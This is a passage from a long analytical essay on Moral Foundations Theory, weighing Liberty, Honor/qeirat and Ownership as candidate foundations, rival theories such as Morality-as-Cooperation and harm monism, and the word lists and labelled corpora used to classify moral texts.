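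There is also good evidence that liberty is culturally widespread. Haidt describes nomadic hunter-gatherers, whose example carries extra weight, as always egalitarian. This evidence comes from anthropologists who observed how people behave, so it does not depend on whether a questionnaire works in translation.

The case for Liberty is weaker on third-party judgment and automatic emotion. In Boehm's account, people gossip about bullies and punish them together, as the first criterion requires, but an individual who helps to bring down a bully may only be protecting himself. The reactance questionnaire has the same limitation because it is about restrictions on oneself. It also relies on people's descriptions of their own reactions, which can't show how quickly a reaction comes. A better test would be to show people a short scene in which one stranger orders another around, and record what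 they feel in the first second.

Haidt relies on chimpanzees that overthrow a dominant male as evidence that Liberty is innately prepared. The chimpanzees may resent domination, but they may also want his position. If the second explanation is right, their behavior is evidence of ambition rather than of a Liberty foundation.

A foundation must also be distinct from the others, and the 2023 revision made this harder to show for Liberty by giving Equality its own foundation. According to Econlib's *some notes from* (2012), Haidt argued in The Righteous Mind that egalitarianism comes more from hatred of domination than from love of equality, so he explained the demand for political equality through Liberty and Care. If a hunter takes more than his share of the meat and the rest of the band turns on him, they could be defending equal shares or resisting a bully. The theory needs evidence that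 these are two different reactions. Even so, Liberty meets the criteria about as well as Purity did in 2013.

### Resisting a bully and being left alone

Atari and colleagues left Liberty out of the MFQ-2 because no cross-culturally valid measure of it existed. That is a good reason not to borrow the American items, but a weaker reason to leave out the concern with liberty itself, since the team was writing new items for all of its other foundations.

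The more serious worry is that adding Liberty would not make the theory less culturally biased. Researchers tested Equality and Proportionality in 19 countries before adding them to the theory. Haidt and his colleagues proposed Liberty after complaints from American readers, and the main study included only people raised in the United States. According to Harper and Rhodes, as of 2021 no large international dataset combined the full MFQ-1 with the liberty items. Several of the items are about how far the government should interfere with business and property, a central argument in American politics. In other places, the people who dominate others may be landlords, in-laws, village elders or soldiers, none of whom the items mention. The scale would measure what libertarians care about most, but it might add very little to a description of a Nepali farmer's moral concerns.

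Defenders of Liberty can answer that hunter-gatherers, who live about as far from American politics as anyone does, also refuse to be ruled. This is a strong argument that people everywhere resent domination, but it does not support the kind of liberty that the scale measures, which is mostly the right to be left alone. In Boehm's account, hunter-gatherers watch each other closely, gossip, and punish anyone who breaks the group's rules, which a libertarian might find oppressive. *The History of Government in Darwinian Liberalism* (Cato Unbound, 2010) quotes the economist Herbert Gintis, who cites Boehm's work to show that small societies without governments still regulate behaviour collectively.

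The same distinction helps with an objection from the other side. Patheos' *Duval vs Haidt* calls Liberty an "inherently individualistic concern". That is a problem for Haidt, who defines moral systems by their function of restraining self-interest and making cooperation possible. The libertarian wish to be left alone does neither, but resistance to domination fits his definition because a group that unites against a bully restrains self-interest and cooperates.

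A fairer measure would therefore use examples of domination that people in each country recognize, such as an official who humiliates villagers or a husband who forbids his wife to see her family. It would also separate anger at bullies from a preference for small government. Agreeing with one existing item, that the government should do more for the common good even if this limits people's freedom, lowers a person's Liberty score, but someone who wants the state to protect tenants from a violent landlord has good reason to agree with it.

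## Honor as a proposed foundation

Honor became a candidate foundation through research in Iran. The MFQ-1 worked badly there, so psychologists interviewed Iranians about their moral values. The interviews drew attention to qeirat, the guarding and protection of female relatives, romantic partners, the wider family and the country. Honor is a broader idea that covers people's worth and reputation in the eyes of others as well as the defense of their families. There is reasonable evidence that qeirat matters morally to many Iranians, but much less evidence that humans everywhere are born prepared to care about honor.

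### Six studies in Iran

*Foundations of morality in Iran* (Atari, Graham and Dehghani, 2020) reports six studies with 1,945 participants. The researchers first gave Iranians a Persian translation of the MFQ-1 and compared the answers with American ones. The comparison failed at all three levels of measurement invariance. Even the general structure of the answers differed between the countries, so a difference between the Iranian and American averages would mean very little.

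The foundations were also more closely connected with one another in Iran than in the United States. This may be partly because some people tend to agree with any statement, which may also partly explain the single clusters in the MFQ-2 data.

*Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* (2026), a review of questionnaires, cites the failed comparison as evidence that the original American results do not hold in many cultures. However, it also mentions an Iranian study in which adding the Persian MFQ-1 to a short personality test slightly improved predictions of who believed conspiracy theories about COVID-19.

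Atari, Graham and Dehghani then interviewed Iranians about their moral values, and qeirat stood out. In the remaining studies, they examined how qeirat values relate to other traits and whether these values help explain attitudes in Iran. They concluded that there is "an additional moral foundation in Iran", beyond the original five.

### An insult after a car crash

Suppose Reza is a passenger while his wife, Leila, is driving. They have a crash, and the other driver insults and curses at Leila. Reza feels he has to defend her, so he gets out and gives the man a strong warning.

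None of the existing foundations quite explains Reza's sense of duty. Under Care, the insult is wrong because it hurts Leila, but an insult to a stranger would be wrong for the same reason. Loyalty is mainly about standing by a group and punishing traitors, and the other driver has betrayed nobody. Authority is about rank, and Leila does not outrank Reza. Purity has little to do with an argument about driving.

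The boundaries are less clear in other cases. If Reza had stayed in the car and looked at his phone, people might have called him disloyal. If the other driver had leered at Leila, Purity might have played a part, since the MFQ-2 version of that foundation is mostly about sexual restraint.

The scene comes from an experiment by Razavi, Shaban-Azad and Srivastava (2019), in *Emotional Reactions to Violations of Honor*. They study gheirat, another spelling of the same Persian word, as an emotion rather than a set of values. They began by interviewing 19 people and identified three kinds of event that provoke it:

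- Someone harms, threatens or insults a loved one.
- An outsider makes a sexual or romantic advance to a loved one, for example by catcalling.
- The loved one breaks the rules, for example by being unfaithful.

"Loved one" is a loose translation of *namoos*, which covers the people and things a person feels protective towards and can include a brother, a religion or a country.

Razavi and colleagues next asked 394 Iranian adults to describe a time when they had felt gheirat and to rate how strongly they would feel it in 104 common situations. The feeling combined hostility, self-blame, boldness and social fear, in proportions that varied with the event. Reactions ranged from physical aggression to hiding the feeling behind a smile. The team's full article, *Gheirat as a Complex Emotional Reaction to Relational Boundary Violations* (2023), adds that people typically feel responsible and insecure.

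In the experiment, 694 Iranians read about events like the crash. The protagonist showed gheirat and warned the other driver in one version, showed sadness in another, and simply discussed repairs in a third. Readers generally judged people who showed gheirat to be warmer but more obstinate. When the situation called for gheirat, they judged men who showed it more favorably than women who did.

### Qeirat and honor

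Honor has more to do with an audience. *Who can I count on* (Wang, Atari and Oyserman, 2024) defines it as a concern with one's social worth and with having other people recognize it. If the crash happened on an empty road, the insult would do little damage to Reza's reputation, but he might still feel he had to protect Leila. His honor would be at stake if a colleague publicly called him a liar, even though he would have nobody to protect.

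Honor can also belong to a group. According to Ashokkumar and Swann (2022), people who violate an honor code threaten the honor of their family or country as well as their own, so members of the group try to make one another follow the code. Honor and qeirat overlap most in this respect.

Psychologists were slow to study honor cultures because they mostly compared East Asians with people of Western heritage, a tradition that Cross and Uskul (2022) describe in *The Pursuit of Honor*. Research on honor has concentrated on other places, such as Turkey, Brazil and the southern United States.

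What counts as honorable varies widely. Wang and colleagues cite research by Uskul, Cross and others in which honor was tied more to family and close others in Turkey and more to individual achievement in the northern United States. In parts of 20th-century Crete, men proved their honor by stealing livestock and flouting the law, while Roman soldiers earned it through strict obedience.

Wang and colleagues tested whether self-reliance, which many psychologists consider central to honor, matters equally in Iran and the United States. They used the Honor Values Scale, whose items include "Reputation matters and should be vigorously defended". The table shows how honor scores correlated with other answers. The first two rows come from surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic, with American samples of 392 and 586 people and an Iranian sample of 201. The last two come from later samples of 120 Americans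 and 107 Iranians.

| Correlation of honor with | United States | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Preferring to trust oneself over official sources | 0.40 and 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Following public health guidelines | −0.04 and −0.02 | 0.18 |
| Treating self-reliance as morally relevant | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Willingness to rely on family | 0.57 | 0.35 |

The researchers predicted that honor would be associated with self-reliance in both countries, but found this only in the United States. They then proposed that honor means showing strength of character, and that what counts as strength depends on the culture.

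Some of their other conclusions need qualifying. Their summary describes honor-minded Americans as tending to ignore public health measures, but honor was almost unrelated to following the guidelines in both American samples. The claim rests on an indirect path, in which honor was associated with self-reliance, and self-reliance with ignoring the guidelines. The correlation between honor and relying on family was, if anything, stronger among Americans than among Iranians, so relying on family is not a distinctively Iranian part of honor.

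The Honor Values Scale also fell short of the usual standards for model fit, and its results don't consistently show which country values honor more. Iranians scored higher than Americans in 2020 (5.11 against 4.76 out of 7), but Americans scored higher in the later samples (4.85 against 4.46). The Iranian participants came from social media and were mostly women, and 85% of the 2020 group described themselves as left-leaning.

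### Starting from interviews

Haidt and Joseph took most of their original list from books, and the theory's developers later wrote a questionnaire to measure it. Respondents can show that they care little about a listed concern, but they cannot add one that the designers overlooked. Interviews let people raise such concerns, which is why researchers could identify qeirat in Iran after years of studies using the MFQ-1.

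Interviews also have weaknesses. They capture values people can put into words, whereas the theory is about quick intuitions. Researchers also have to decide how broadly to describe what they hear. The same remarks about protecting a sister could support a foundation called Qeirat, Family or Honor, and each would imply something different about people in other countries.

The comparison is also lopsided. The same open interviews with Texans or Belgians might also reveal concerns that the five foundations leave out. A concern found in interviews in one country is a good hypothesis about human nature, but researchers then have to look for it in other countries.

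### Honor and the five criteria

The table applies the theory's 2013 criteria to Honor, including qeirat as one form of it.

| Criterion | Evidence in favor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party judgment | People with nothing at stake judge how others respond to insults and infidelity | The judgments are often about the response rather than the original offense |
| Automatic emotion | People report strong anger and shame when someone insults their family | The evidence comes from memories and imagined situations |
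| Culturally widespread | Honor matters in parts of the Middle East, the Mediterranean and the Americas | What counts as honorable differs greatly between them |
| Innate preparedness | Males of many primate species guard their mates | Guarding a mate may be simple competition, and it does not explain defending a brother |
| Evolutionary model | A reputation for toughness deters thieves and bullies where there are no police | The model emphasizes self-reliance, which was unrelated to honor in Iran |

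The evidence on third-party judgment is the best of the five. *The role of honour in interpersonal, intrapersonal and intergroup processes* (Uskul, Cross and Günsoy, 2023) describes studies in which people read about a wife's infidelity. Compared with northerners in the United States, Brazilians, Chileans, Latino Americans and U.S. southerners thought the infidelity did more damage to the husband's honor, and they were less critical when he responded aggressively.

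In-Mind's *Honor and Emotion* describes a study in which Pakistanis and European Americans recalled and wrote about times when someone had belittled their family. Both groups mostly described verbal insults, but the Pakistanis reported more anger and shame. This shows that the reaction is strong, but researchers cannot tell from written memories how quickly it came.

The evolutionary case is awkward because the best-developed model fits American honor better than qeirat. If nobody enforces the law, a man known to retaliate will lose fewer animals to thieves. That explains why toughness is useful and why honor may fade where the police are reliable. But people could learn this from experience and from one another, without any innate preparation.

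A more natural explanation for qeirat is that people who protect their relatives help to pass on the genes they share. Rezvani Nejad and colleagues (2021) report in their *Commentary on Atari, Graham, & Dehghani, 2020* that Iranians' intentions to help relatives reflect the relatives' reproductive value, roughly how many children they can still expect to have. This supports an evolved bias towards helping certain relatives. But for qeirat to be a moral foundation, people would also have to condemn a stranger who fails to protect his own sister.

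### A blend of existing foundations?

Skeptics can argue that qeirat combines Loyalty to the family, Authority over women and Purity about sex. Those who defend it as a separate foundation reply that it explained aspects of Iranian moral values that the original five foundations did not. That result would be persuasive if researchers had measured the five well, but they used the MFQ-1, which measures them poorly in Iran.

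A made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose Loyalty alone drives some attitude, with a correlation of 0.5. Suppose too that the MFQ-1 Loyalty score and a new qeirat score both measure Loyalty and nothing else, and that half of the variation in each score is unrelated noise. Each score then correlates with the attitude at 0.5 × √0.5 ≈ 0.354, and the two scores correlate with each other at 0.5. If a researcher uses both to predict the attitude, the standardized coefficient for qeirat is

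0.354 / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.24

In this example, the qeirat score measures only Loyalty, but it seems to add something beyond Loyalty because it captures information about Loyalty that the noisy Loyalty score missed.

A better questionnaire would not entirely solve the problem. The MFQ-2's Loyalty items leave out the family, so a scale about protecting relatives might improve predictions just by filling that gap.

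Results on victim blaming seem to support the skeptics. *Qeirat Values and Victim Blaming in Iran* (Karimi-Malekabadi and Falahatpishe Baboli, 2023) surveyed 411 Iranians and found that those with stronger qeirat values were much more likely to blame victims of sexual assault. But after controlling for the five foundations, religiosity and *haya*, a set of rules about women's roles and dress, qeirat no longer predicted blame, while higher Authority, lower Care, haya and religiosity still did.

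This is weaker evidence against an effect of qeirat than it looks. The researchers think qeirat leads people to accept haya, which leads them to blame victims. Suppose each extra point of qeirat raises haya by 0.8 points, and each extra point of haya raises blame by 0.5. Each extra point of qeirat then raises blame by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 points, but comparing people with the same haya score would show no effect of qeirat. The data fit the researchers' account, but they would also fit one in which strict gender rules produce both qeirat and victim blaming.

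The rival theory of Morality-as-Cooperation divides much of what qeirat involves among its family, group and heroism domains. *Morality-as-Cooperation Theory in Iran* validates a Persian version of the theory's questionnaire. If the family and heroism scores accounted for everything that qeirat scores predict, researchers would have little reason to add Honor as a single foundation.

### A local value?

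Atari, Graham and Dehghani describe an additional foundation "in Iran", but the theory does not really allow for foundations that exist in only one country. If qeirat is a foundation, Norwegians are born with it too, but their culture develops it little. If it is only Iranian, it is a virtue in the theory's terms, something that a culture builds from foundations everyone shares.

Defenders can point out that a foundation doesn't have to be visible everywhere. People in many countries also care intensely about honor. There is also little reason to think Iranians have a wholly different moral psychology. When Yazdanpanah, Soltani and colleagues (2021) asked Iranians to judge everyday situations, the factors behind most of their judgments matched those in an American study: whether someone broke a norm, whether they meant to, and the feelings involved.

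Evidence of honor elsewhere, however, is not necessarily evidence of qeirat. Wang and colleagues, including Atari, suggest that "honor does not entail any fixed set of practices or intuitions". If they are right, honor is a desire to be seen living up to whatever one's culture admires, such as obedience in a Roman legion or self-reliance in Texas. That desire may well be universal, but its content would depend on other values, and a foundation is supposed to have some content of its own. Protecting one's family is more specific and therefore a more promising candidate than honor in general.

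### Men who guard and women who are guarded

*Honor as Cultural Mindset* (Novin and Oyserman, 2016) explains that men gain honor through strength and the power to protect, while women gain it through modesty and chastity. Critics may therefore suspect that qeirat is a set of gender roles rather than a moral foundation.

Those roles can do great harm. Uskul, Cross and Günsoy describe a study in which people read about a man who rapes his wife after learning she has been unfaithful. Turkish participants were more likely than British or German ones to blame her, and less likely to call it rape. *Legal Himpathy and Femicide in Iran* examines reactions to the 2022 killing of 17-year-old Mona Heydari by her husband. Most online commenters condemned the killing, but a significant minority invoked gheirat and blamed the victim.

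Qeirat could still be a foundation despite the harm, because the theory describes what people moralize, not what they should. Purity is already on the list of foundations, and gender roles affect it too, since many cultures demand chastity mainly of women.

A better version of the objection is that if a foundation is part of human nature, men and women should share some core intuition, even if their culture teaches them to express it differently. The work on gheirat suggests that this core could be a wish to protect close relatives, with culture adding the rule that men do the guarding. About half of the Iranians in the larger studies were women, and participants reported on gheirat towards fathers and brothers as well as mothers and sisters. But Atari, Graham and Dehghani include the protection of female kin in their definition of qeirat, so a scale built on that definition will measure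 the gender role along with any deeper intuition.

### Evidence that would decide

Researchers could start by asking people in many countries, including the United States, the same open questions that led to the proposal of qeirat. If the duty to protect relatives comes up often in places with very different gender roles, it will look much less like a local value.

Researchers could then write items about protecting relatives, using local examples, and give them alongside the MFQ-2. Because the MFQ-2's scales are more reliable, a new score would be less likely to improve predictions merely by compensating for their measurement error. *The Revised Moral Foundations in Iran* has already tested the MFQ-2 there, with samples of 392 and 989 people.

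Interviews could also distinguish moral conviction from obedience. For *Behind the Veil*, Masroori asked 32 recent Iranian emigrants to Australia, half of them women, to judge practices that give men more rights in the family and to explain their judgments. Someone might say that a brother must protect his sister because the law or religion demands it, or because it would be wrong not to, whatever the rules.

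Experiments could test the rival explanations more directly by changing one detail of the car crash at a time. If people in many countries condemn Reza for ignoring the insult only when others are watching, their concern is reputation. If they also condemn him when no one is watching, and do so more harshly when the victim is his wife or brother rather than a stranger, that would favor a concern with protecting family. If they condemn a silent husband but not a silent wife, they are probably enforcing a gender role. If reliable measures of Loyalty, Authority, Purity and Care predict all of these judgments, the theory does not need another foundation to explain them.

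## How to decide which foundations belong on the list

Even if experiments like these favored Honor, psychologists would still have to decide how much evidence a concern needs to be listed as a foundation. The theory's developers have never settled on a number of foundations, and Graham and colleagues think there may be only five or there may be dozens, but certainly more than one. They compare the problem to counting planets. Millions of objects orbit the sun. Six planets, including Earth, are so easy to see that several ancient civilizations recorded them, but astronomers have argued about which of the fainter objects count as planets. Similarly, many features of human nature affect moral judgment, and Graham and colleagues want to identify the ones that best explain moral disagreement.

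How many foundations to list depends partly on what a researcher wants to explain. Levine points out in *Jonathan Haidt's six foundations of morality* that Haidt's team looks for very broad categories and will accept looser correlations to get them. A team that wanted to explain why two sisters with the same upbringing and politics disagree might need a much longer list.

### Can an open list be wrong?

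In 2007 the theory's developers offered $1,000 to anyone who could demonstrate an additional foundation or show that any of the five should be merged or dropped. Nobody won the full prize, which required data as well as a theoretical argument, but three entries, all proposing additions, earned $500 each. John Jost proposed liberty, Elizabeth Shulman and Andrew Mastronarde proposed a concern about waste, and the anthropologist Polly Wiessner proposed ownership. Since then Fairness has become two foundations, and the other four have remained on the list.

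Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland objected in 2011 that the number of foundations looked contrived, because the list ignored equally good candidates such as industry and modesty. They also argued that claims about innateness are "hand waving" without support from genetics, neurobiology and developmental psychology. Haidt and Joseph replied the same year with a more detailed account of the mental mechanisms they had in mind.

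Graham and colleagues later agreed that research on children is a crucial test but refused to look for genes. They noted that nobody could find a set of genes that explained even 5% of the variation in height, although culture affects height far less than it affects loyalty. By 2022, geneticists could explain about 40% of that variation among people of European ancestry. But they needed data from more than five million people, and height is much easier to measure than loyalty, so it is still unreasonable to demand genes for each foundation.

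The more serious problem is that it is unclear what would count against a foundation already on the list. Graham and colleagues know of no sign of Purity in other primates, but they presume that it evolved most recently, perhaps alongside religion in the past one or two hundred thousand years. If so, its absence in chimpanzees is no evidence against it. Evidence from hunter-gatherers is supposed to carry extra weight, and most hunter-gatherer societies have no chiefs. The explanation offered is that hunter-gatherers have the Authority foundation but suppress its effects. Both explanations are plausible, but if every counterexample can be explained in this way, no evidence could rule out a foundation.

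Moral Foundations Theory has a procedure for adding foundations but, so far, no working procedure for removing them. An open list can still be scientific. Chemists kept adding elements for two centuries, but they could also remove a supposed element by showing that it was a compound.

### Ownership as a test case

Atari and Haidt argue in *Ownership is (likely to be) a moral foundation* (2023) that ownership meets the theory's five criteria. They were responding to *Ownership psychology as a cognitive adaptation* (2023), in which the anthropologist Pascal Boyer traces ownership to two evolved mental systems, one for competing over resources and one for cooperating. Together these systems produce quick intuitions such as "this is hers", even about a seat on a bus or a place in a queue.

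Ownership looks promising as a foundation. People condemn thefts from strangers, usually without needing time to think. According to Wiessner, issues of property arise everywhere, even among the !Kung, hunter-gatherers in southern Africa. Many animals guard territories. The evidence from infants is more disputed, because a baby who expects people to keep what they are holding may understand possession but not ownership.

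Ownership also has an existing evolutionary model, the Hawk-Dove game. Suppose two animals want a territory worth 4 units, and an animal that loses a fight loses 10 units. Each is equally likely to win a fight, and each holds the territory half the time. If all animals fight for what they hold and otherwise give way, there are no fights, and each gets 4 units half the time, an average of 2.

An animal that always fights does worse in this population. It gets 4 when it holds the territory, but it can expect only (4 − 10) / 2 = −3 when it attacks a holder, so it averages 0.5. An animal that never fights does worse too. It gets nothing from a holder, and when it is the holder, neither animal fights, so it gets the territory only half the time, for an average of 2. Overall, it averages 1. Nobody gains by abandoning respect for possession, so it is stable.

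The arithmetic works equally well for the opposite rule, in which the holder always gives way to the newcomer. So the model explains why animals benefit from some rule about possession, but not why the holder wins. It also doesn't explain why a bystander should care who gets the territory, which is the moral part.

A new foundation must also be distinct from the existing ones. André, Fitouchi and Baumard, also responding to Boyer, argue that ownership rests solely on cooperation. If they are right, ownership may be a branch of fairness. But suppose a woman wins a lottery and a thief takes a little of the money, which she never misses. She did nothing to earn the winnings, so Proportionality hardly explains why the theft is wrong. If the thief is poor, Equality even counts in favor of the theft. Most people would still condemn the theft, which is a good reason to treat ownership as a separate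 concern.

Ownership therefore has about as strong a case as several foundations already on the list, but honesty, modesty and many other concerns might too. People often gossip about liars, for example, and get angry with them quickly. The criteria do exclude recent issues such as software piracy, which has no evolutionary history, but the theory already treats those as new triggers for old foundations. The criteria also set no threshold for inclusion. Paul Ekman, whose criteria for basic emotions served as the model, began with six emotions and later thought that perhaps seventeen qualified.

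The length of the list therefore depends mainly on the requirement that foundations be distinct, and psychologists have not agreed on how similar two concerns can be before they count as one. Iyer, one of the theory's developers, questioned whether it was useful to separate Loyalty from Authority. Another researcher proposed dividing Purity into food and sex. In 2013 the team rejected equality as a foundation because they considered it a special case of equity, but ten years later they added it to the list.

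### Deriving the list from cooperation

Oliver Curry's theory of Morality-as-Cooperation starts from a principle instead of a collection of candidates. Game theorists study situations in which everyone can gain by working together, and Curry counts each type of solution as part of morality. The table shows approximate matches between his seven concerns and the other list.

| Problem of cooperation | Solution | Concern | Closest foundation |
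|---|---|---|---|
| Shared genes | Help relatives | Family | None, though qeirat overlaps |
| Coordination | Work with your group | Group | Loyalty |
| Exchange over time | Return favors | Reciprocity | Proportionality |
| Conflict | Display strength and courage | Heroism | None, though Honor overlaps |
| Conflict | Give way to superiors | Deference | Authority |
| Conflict | Divide what is in dispute | Fairness | Equality |
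| Conflict | Respect prior possession | Property | Ownership (candidate) |

The length of a derived list still depends on how the theorist groups the concerns. For example, four of the seven concerns are ways of settling conflicts, and another theorist could reasonably count them as one.

Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse (2019) tested the theory on ethnographies of 60 societies. They looked for passages that recorded a moral judgment of any of the seven behaviors, and the judgment was almost always favorable. Most of the seven appeared in most of the societies, and about equally often in every region of the world. In 2024 Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the search to 256 societies by using a computer to count words associated with each behavior, and again found most of the seven in most societies. Counting words is cruder, because it can count a mention of brothers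 even when the passage isn't about what they owe one another.

This is much broader evidence than any questionnaire has provided, and it covers societies where nobody fills in online surveys. The results support the claim that people everywhere value these seven kinds of cooperation. They don't show whether morality contains anything else, because the researchers searched only for those seven.

Purity is the obvious candidate for a moral concern that isn't about cooperation. Atari and colleagues cite research among Brahmins in India, who considered it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death, because they believed death brings pollution. It is hard to see what problem of cooperation this rule solves. Defenders of Curry's theory could say that the son is showing deference to his father or commitment to his community. That may be true, but almost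 any shared rule could count as cooperation by that standard. If they don't argue this way, their theory has an advantage over an open list, because a widespread moral concern unrelated to cooperation would refute it.

### Is it all harm?

The psychologist Kurt Gray and his colleagues think the list should have only one foundation, harm. In their account, every moral judgment fits a template in which someone deliberately makes someone else suffer, and people disagree about morality because they see different things as harmful. Sam Harris similarly argued that believers condemn desecrating the Qur'an because they expect it to bring harm in this world or the next.

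The best evidence for this account concerns acts that seem to have no victim. In five experiments reported in 2014, Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward found that such acts made people think of harm and suffering, apparently without deliberate effort. If people automatically see a victim, the acts that researchers call "harmless wrongs" don't seem harmless to the people judging them. Gray and Jonathan Keeney also argued that studies comparing Purity with Care had used badly matched examples. Several used a man who has sex with a dead chicken, which is much stranger than an ordinary assault, so people may be reacting to the act's weirdness rather than its impurity.

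Pluralists reply that harm can explain everything only if the word stretches to cover anything people think is bad. An essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes the harm-based theory as impressively simple but possibly too good to be true. Graham and colleagues list findings that the theory cannot explain, including experiments in which bad smells or dirty rooms made people's moral judgments harsher. Those experiments were a poor choice, because when Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined the available studies in 2015, they found a very small effect that disappeared when they corrected for unpublished results.

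Other findings are better evidence for pluralism. When Cannon and colleagues recorded tiny facial movements, the muscle associated with disgust was most active for Purity violations, and the one associated with anger was most active for Care violations. Intent also matters less when people judge incest, which is hard to explain with a template built around deliberate harm. Still, different emotions could accompany a single underlying judgment that someone is suffering.

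A fair test would need a definition of harm that lets someone condemn an act without considering it harmful. Researchers could persuade participants that an act hurts nobody, check that they believe it, and see whether they still condemn the act as strongly. If they do, harm is not the whole of morality. But two separate moral concerns would explain that result as well as seven would, so refuting Gray would not show that the official list is correct.

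### Similar judgments, different self-descriptions

All these theories rely partly on people's descriptions of their own morality. The political scientists Jack Blumenau and Benjamin Lauderdale tested how well such descriptions match judgments of particular acts. They surveyed 1,598 people in the United Kingdom and 2,375 in the United States, using 74 short scenarios, each written to depict a violation of one of the original five foundations. Each person compared six pairs of scenarios and said which act in each pair was worse, or that the two were equally bad. One pair included a man who lies about how many days he has taken off work and a man who punishes his dog by leaving it out in the rain.

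From these choices, Blumenau and Lauderdale estimated how severe people considered each act. Leaving out ties, their model is

log-odds of choosing A as worse = severity of A − severity of B

If A is one unit more severe than B, roughly 73% of people choose A (odds of about 2.7 to 1). The researchers then estimated severity separately for people on the left and the right. In another survey, 2,321 Americans compared items from the MFQ-1 in the same way, choosing the statement they agreed with more or the consideration more relevant to their moral thinking.

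| Groups compared | Correlation for concrete acts | Correlation for MFQ-1 items |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right, UK | 0.94 | Not tested |
| Liberals and conservatives, US | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| Strong liberals and strong conservatives, US | 0.82 | 0.05 |

Americans largely agreed about which acts are worst, even when they disagreed about which principles matter most. Liberals and conservatives both judged Purity violations about as severely as Care and Fairness violations, although people who compared questionnaire items ranked Purity lower. The similar judgments count against the claim that liberals lack intuitions about Purity, and they modestly support Purity as a foundation, since a foundation should be widely shared.

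The high correlations do not rule out real political differences, and conservatives did put somewhat more weight on Loyalty. If some acts are trivial and others are appalling, people can agree on the overall order and still differ about the acts in between. Blumenau and Lauderdale avoided political topics, which makes agreement more likely, and their scenarios are not a representative sample of wrongdoing. The MFQ-1 correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 30 items. Even so, the contrast is too large to dismiss.

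This means that the categories researchers derive from a questionnaire may describe how people talk about their morality, and in the United States that talk follows party lines. In Blumenau and Lauderdale's study, the foundation that an act violated explained only 38% of the variation in severity in Britain and 31% in the United States. The study used only scenarios that violate one of the original five foundations, so it could not reveal a sixth.

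### What different kinds of evidence can show

Factor analysis can reveal that one score combines two concerns, as it did for Fairness. It cannot detect a concern that everyone shares equally, because it works from differences between people. For example, a survey of how many legs people have would not produce a "leg factor", because almost everyone has two. More than one list can also fit the same data well. *Morality-as-Cooperation Theory in Iran* reports that Curry's seven concerns fitted the answers of 552 Iranians well, but so did a version that grouped them under individualizing and binding headings.

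Ethnography is better at finding shared concerns and can cover people whom surveys miss. But a concern can be universal without being innate. Graham and colleagues note that every society has found ways to carry water, though nobody thinks people have an instinct for using buckets. To show that a concern is innate, researchers also need evidence from infants or other primates.

Asking people to describe their moral concerns in their own words can reveal what a list has left out. When the theory's developers asked people what they felt guilty about, people mentioned dishonesty most often, yet honesty is not on the developers' list and has no separate place on Curry's. However, people have far more chances to lie than to commit treason, so how often a concern comes up is a poor guide to whether it is a foundation.

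Researchers can test how useful a list is by how well it predicts other measures, but the result depends on what they try to predict. In a second Iranian sample of 370 people, adding Curry's questionnaire to the short MFQ-1 improved predictions of most other value scales, but the researchers had chosen scales that matched his seven concerns. In Turkey, the MFQ-2 predicted attitudes better than Curry's questionnaire did, but it was worse at predicting behavior. Someone who wants to predict votes may therefore need a different list from someone who wants to predict generosity, and neither list has to match the intuitions people are born with.

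## Word lists and labelled texts built on five foundations

A program that sorts texts by moral concern needs a fixed list of foundations, although psychologists can leave the list open. Researchers usually define each foundation, turn the definitions into a word list or a guide for human annotators, and have the annotators label several thousand texts. They then combine conflicting labels and train a classifier, a program that learns to predict the combined labels for new texts. Culture and the choice of foundations affect each of these steps.

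A commenter might write, "The boss's nephew got the whole bonus and the rest of us got nothing." The commenter may mean that the nephew hadn't earned the money (Proportionality) or that everyone should have had a share (Equality). In a scheme with five foundations, both readings get the label Fairness.

### Counting moral words

The simplest tool is a word list. In 2009, Graham, Haidt and Nosek used one, the Moral Foundations Dictionary, to compare liberal and conservative sermons. *Morality-based Assertion and Homophily on Social Media* (2021) says the dictionary contains 156 words and 168 word stems. They cover the virtues and vices of the five foundations and include some general moral terms. A program calculates the percentage of a text's words that match each foundation, so a 200-word text with four Loyalty words scores 2% on Loyalty.

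The method is easy to run and anyone can check it, but it ignores context. The comment about the nephew contains no obviously moral word and would probably score zero, while a program that looks for "fairly" also counts it in "a fairly universal protocol", where it has no moral meaning. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by Brendan Kennedy and colleagues, who compared people's Facebook updates with their MFQ-1 answers to test whether these words reveal what people care about. People with higher Care, Fairness and Purity scores used more of the matching words, but the study found no such relationship for Authority or Loyalty.

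Version 2.0 of the dictionary, by Jeremy Frimer and colleagues (2019), expanded the list to 2,014 words, each in a single category. The extended dictionary, by Frederic Hopp and colleagues (2021), uses crowd-sourced judgments to give each word a probability for every foundation. Both kept the same five foundations, so words about other concerns had to be placed under one of the five or left out. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) includes an extract from version 2.0 that lists "dishonor" under Subversion, the vice opposite Authority, so a story about a family's dishonor would count as a story about Authority.

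Researchers have translated the English word list into other languages. *Development and Validation of the Japanese Moral Foundations Dictionary* (2018) describes a semi-automatic method that started from the English terms and produced 718 Japanese ones. For *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), researchers translated the extended dictionary into five languages and then back into English. The average similarity to the original ranged from 0.81 for Hindi to 0.68 for Arabic, and native speakers checked the doubtful words. These checks can catch bad translations, but they can't show that the list is missing an Arabic word for a concern absent from the English list, because they only cover words translated from English.

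### Asking people to read the texts

Human annotators can understand a comment that contains no moral vocabulary. The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, which Joe Hoover and colleagues released in 2020, has 35,108 English tweets and ten possible moral labels, a virtue and a vice for each of the five foundations. Virtues and vices have separate labels because a tweet that condemns cruelty doesn't necessarily express care. The tweets are grouped into seven topics, most of them American: Black Lives Matter, All Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests, a presidential election, Hurricane Sandy, #MeToo and hate speech.

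Researchers disagree on what to call the vice opposite Fairness. Most descriptions of the corpus call it cheating, which mainly violates Proportionality, but Trager and colleagues list it as inequality, which violates Equality.

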